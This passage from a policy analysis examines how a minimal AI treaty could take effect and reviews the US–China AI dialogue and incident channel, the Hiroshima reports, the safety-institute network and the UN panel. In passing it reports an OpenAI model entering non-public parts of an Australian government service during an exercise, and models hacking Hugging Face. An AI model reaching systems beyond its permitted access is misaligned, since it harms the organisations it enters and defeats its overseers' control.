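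The register could also make the treaty's organisation a regulator of AI companies. Bayer says the conditions are meant to ensure transparency and safety, not to restrict access, but a company that needs the organisation's approval to offer a model, and can lose that approval, effectively needs a licence. The organisation would be a regulator if it decided who kept a licence. If each government decided for its own companies instead, the organisation would have little power over a government that protected them, and the register would not create the pressure Bayer wants.

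A minimal treaty could still include a list of APIs, with each operator's name, country, available models and emergency contact. Companies could add warnings about customers they had banned. Governments could use the list to find the right engineer quickly during an incident, but nobody would need permission to launch a model.

### Entry into force and withdrawal

Negotiators must decide how many countries have to ratify before a treaty takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires 44 named countries to ratify, and it is still not in force thirty years later. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries to ratify, including industrialized countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia.

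An AI treaty could set a similar rule for compute. The United States has about 75% of the world's total and China has 15%, so the treaty would need a threshold above 85% to guarantee that both were members, and either could then block it by staying out. With a threshold of 80%, the United States could join with other countries to bring the treaty into force without China.

A warning system can take effect with only a few members, because a country that starts sending warnings early loses little. The nuclear notification convention needed only three countries to enter into force, and others could apply it provisionally before ratifying. An AI treaty could start its warning system the same way and delay the duties to declare chips and training runs until both the United States and China had joined.

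Ratification by the United States is uncertain because a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but a later president can abandon it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, left it in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

A country can also remain a member and stop reporting. Formal withdrawal is more useful to the other members, because they learn when the reports will end and may realize that something has changed. A minimal treaty could require a year's notice, as the nuclear convention does. It could also require a country that leaves to finish reporting on incidents that began while it was a member, and to keep other members' reports confidential. These rules would not prevent a determined government from leaving, but it would still be obliged to explain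 an accident that had already happened.

### Whether a weak treaty would replace a stronger one

A weak treaty could do harm if governments used it as an excuse to avoid a stronger one. Ministers might tell voters that they had dealt with the danger, and the few officials who understand AI might spend years improving the forms for reporting incidents. Villalobos and Maas also warn that some governments treat a treaty's minimum duties as the most they need to do, even when the text allows them to do more.

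Downs and colleagues describe a similar case in the Mediterranean. Governments there reached a consensus on pollution by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping, and they set up no way to enforce the modest targets that remained. The plan kept its members because it required very little of them, but pollution got worse.

It is hard to know whether a stricter agreement would have been possible in that case or on climate change. The climate convention set no binding limits partly because the United States would not accept them, so rejecting it might have left the world with no agreement. The same may be true of AI today. A narrow treaty is most likely to displace a stricter one when a government that was ready to accept limits settles for reports, but MIRI's team says the political will for strict limits does not yet exist.

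That could change after a serious accident, so the treaty should make it easy to reopen the question. It could say that members remain free to agree on stricter rules among themselves. It could also require them to meet within 30 days if, for example, two of them reported a loss of control in the same year. The meeting could not force anyone to accept limits, but a government that opposed them would have to explain why.

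## What existing AI arrangements of this kind have delivered

Governments already have several arrangements for sharing information or talking about AI. None is a treaty, and none involves pooling resources. The arrangement between the United States and China is the newest and vaguest. It also matters most, because a minimal treaty would be worth little without those two countries.

### How the two governments got to an agreement

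American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called the talks constructive (Xu and Yang 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*). That August, a Chinese statement pointed to a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but it didn't happen. By September 2026, the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

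The two sides had also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the American team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, saw them as a specialised way to manage risk. China seemed to see them more as a way to support the whole relationship, as climate talks had been.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to try intergovernmental dialogue on AI again. The announcement was modest. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the plan on 19 May in response to a question at a daily briefing, and he gave no date or agenda. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and concluded that they meant different things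 by "stability". She called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity", a description that would also fit what they later agreed on AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that talks could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the governments had not yet decided who would attend, where to meet or what to discuss. China reportedly wanted technical talks this time, whereas by McGuire's account it had sent diplomats to the earlier talks in Geneva.

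The talks took place in New York around 20 September, about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, and the United States proposed its alert system for AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue, although they had already held AI talks in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the exchanges were part of trade consultations, so the same senior officials were handling both AI accidents and tariffs.

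Both governments had been dismissive in public. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called Dario Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help America. On the morning of his talks with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with the proposal Trump's Treasury secretary had just made.

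She also describes a plan that Amodei had proposed to the UN Security Council the day before. He would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and a global alert system would come last. The United States and China have started with the alert system, which covers only their two countries, and have not agreed on any ban or verification.

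### Two versions of the same text

The White House published the American text late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese text the next day, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each text covers the dialogue and the channel in three sentences.

| | White House | China |
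|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Status of the dialogue** | The countries "established" it | They agree on its establishment |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | They agreed to establish one for SI incidents | They agree to establish one for AI incidents |

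The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text uses only the older term. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the difference probably has no practical effect yet. It would matter in a treaty, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.

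More importantly, in both texts the governments agreed to set up a channel but did not promise to use it. A government that had an accident and kept quiet about it would not have violated either text.

China listed the AI agreement seventh of eight items. Below the list, it added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A warning about an accident with a military AI system might therefore go through a different line from a warning about an accident at a company, and somebody would have to decide which kind of accident it was before sending the warning.

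Washington was quick to say that the agreement had limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bayer hopes that narrow cooperation will widen over time, which is more or less what Kratsios ruled out.

### What Bessent added, and what nobody has specified

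Bessent went further than the September texts in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned against illusions about their differences.

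Exchanging test methods is a sensible first step because methods reveal much less than scores. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. But these were the American side's expectations, and China's public summary did not mention testing.

Few details of how the channel would work are public still. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found no public answer to those questions, or to who would staff the line and what should happen after an alert. Bessent spoke of notifying the other side swiftly, but neither government has published a deadline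 in hours.

According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche thinks the lack of shared criteria is dangerous because one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An accident in June 2026 shows how easily that could happen. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

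If the model had entered a Chinese government service instead, American officials could reasonably have said that no warning was due because health statistics have nothing to do with national security. Chinese officials who found an American AI system inside a government network would probably have suspected espionage. The sender could easily classify as trivial the kind of case that most needs a warning. Australia, the actual victim, isn't part of the channel.

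The same summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The company's chief executive told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defence, so it used an open Chinese model that anyone could download. A hotline between governments would have helped only if officials had passed a warning to the company's engineers during the attack.

### The Shenzhen meeting

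Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a publicly warm, hour-long meeting, their third of the year. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

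The Chinese account of the meeting, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), includes one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said the countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI security risks, and keep AI under human control. It also reports that Trump named super intelligence, after farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. It mentions neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which might eventually cover the dialogue and the channel.

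In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent counts an agreement on military AI among the trip's major achievements. The Chinese account has nothing specific on military decisions. Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". An air-defence gun that fires by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

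Even the broad version is a principle about conduct and creates no duty to report anything. It does go further than the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

On the day of the meeting, Trump also spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position is compatible with a channel between two governments, but it makes a treaty with a secretariat seem unlikely.

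It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as that exchange. By early December, neither had announced a separate session of experts, and there was no public report of anyone using the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

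### Company reports under the Hiroshima process

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The code is part of the G7's Hiroshima process, which had the support of 49 countries and regions by May 2024, but not China. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting system for the code.

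Companies submit the reports to the OECD, unlike in a treaty where states report to each other. Each company fills in a seven-part questionnaire on matters such as how it identifies risks, secures its models and handles incidents. The OECD puts the answers online and expects an update each year.

Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, several Japanese companies, and a private school in South Korea. Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers were missing.

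Most of the questions are about policies. A company can explain at length how it decides whether a model is dangerous without giving any test scores, and it doesn't have to list its training runs, chips or accidents. Nobody checks whether the answers are true. A government that read all twenty reports would learn how careful the companies say they are but almost nothing about what they are building.

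Filling in the form may help a company internally, because somebody has to find out who is responsible for what. But there is no clear public case of a company delaying or changing a model because of it. The form also did not visibly make the industry more open. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell in the same year, although the index had become stricter and measures different things.

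### The network of national institutes

Ten governments founded a network of AI safety institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They agreed to work together on research, testing and guidance, but no member has to share any particular information.

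The network has done more practical work than the other arrangements. By the summer of 2025 its members had run three joint testing exercises. In the first, they tested one of Meta's open models for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The third covered AI agents and included tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive data. The exercises were mostly about testing methods. If two institutes give the same model the same test and get different scores, that is a problem for a treaty that compares members' scores, and it is better to discover it while working with cooperative partners.

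In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes their work accurately but drops the word "Safety", as the American institute had done with its own name that June.

Good evidence shows that testing by government institutes changes what companies do. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute found ways around safeguards that OpenAI then repaired. But both institutes were working under their own arrangements with the company, so these repairs can't be credited to the network, though it may have improved the institutes' methods.

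China is the most obvious country missing from the network. Bessent's plan to exchange test methods with China would start a second, smaller version of the network's work. In the joint exercises, every institute could run the tests without asking for access because Meta had published its model's weights. American and Chinese testers could do the same with an open-weight Chinese model, and neither government would have to reveal anything new.

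### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states. The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write one summary report a year. The General Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, and confined both bodies to non-military uses of AI. It set the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

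No state has to report anything to either body. The panel works from published research and whatever people choose to tell it, so it can't learn about an unreleased model unless a company volunteers the information. It might still help by narrowing the range of guesses about where the danger begins, as Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment suggests.

China supports both bodies. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. American and Chinese scientists still both sit on the panel, which is one advantage of appointing individuals instead of governments. But appointing individuals also means that the panel's conclusions bind nobody, and the United States can say it never wanted the panel.

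Roytburg sees a possible sign that the panel influenced Xi. In September Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, told the Security Council that AI must demonstrably remain under human control, and a day later Xi said something very similar at the White House. But Chinese officials had used that phrase since at least October 2023, before the panel existed, so Bengio and Xi were more likely both repeating a stock phrase.

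### The same four questions for each

| | Is it binding? | Do both rivals belong? | Does anyone check? | Has it changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US–China dialogue and channel** | No | Yes | No | No public sign of it |
| **Hiroshima reports** | No | American companies only | No | No clear case |
| **Network of institutes** | No | The United States only | Members compare test results, not each other's honesty | Single institutes have; the network's part is unclear |
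| **UN panel and dialogue** | No | China supports both; the US opposed the panel | Experts review published evidence | Too early to tell |

The arrangements that have produced the most information do not include China. The one between the United States and China has not yet produced a public report, a test result or a known warning. Downs and colleagues would have predicted roughly this, since they expect states to accept only what they were ready to do anyway. But there are only four cases, all less than three years old, so the pattern could also be an accident of timing.

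What participants report seems to matter at least as much as whether they have to report it, so it would be unfair to judge these arrangements too harshly for lacking binding force. OpenAI fixed its agent's flaws in a day without any treaty, because testers showed it specific problems and it had every reason to fix them. A questionnaire about policies would not be very informative even if the law required answers.

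### Talk without commitment, or a habit of contact

A sceptic can point out that the United States and China held a constructive meeting in 2024 and China announced a second, but nothing followed for two years. The new dialogue took more than twice as long to begin as Bessent's longest estimate, and its first meeting was attached to trade talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the September summit.

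That connection to trade is a weakness. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think that new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington will test the improved relations. If the truce fails, the AI talks may end too. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States over an unrelated dispute, a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the House of Representatives.

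A channel can also fail when someone needs it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. China may have wanted to show its anger, or may have feared that a working hotline would encourage American risk-taking, and either motive could also lead a government to refuse a call after an AI accident.

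*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) offers a hopeful reading of the same facts. Officials who already know each other can settle a confusing situation faster than strangers can, and meetings without commitments let them get to know each other. CBS News also cites analysts who valued the summit's working groups because the groups could stop disputes from escalating. From the Chinese side, Xiao argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

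The Soviet–American hotline supports this view up to a point. For its first four years it carried little except test messages and greetings. Then, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent planes towards it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow why he had sent them, so that the Soviets wouldn't think the United States was intervening in the war. An AI channel would be for this sort of message, about something alarming that isn't an attack.

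The US–Soviet hotline worked in 1967 because the two governments had built it properly. Their agreement of June 1963 specified the machines, the cable route and a backup radio link. The line was running ten weeks later, and operators tested it every hour. By early December 2026, ten weeks after the US–China agreement on AI incidents, there was no public sign of an office, a duty officer or a test message. The governments may have arranged these privately, and they have some reason to. If they haven't, sending a test message would be the easiest next step. They could also run an exercise about a fictional escaped AI agent, which would soon reveal whether they mean the same thing by "incident".
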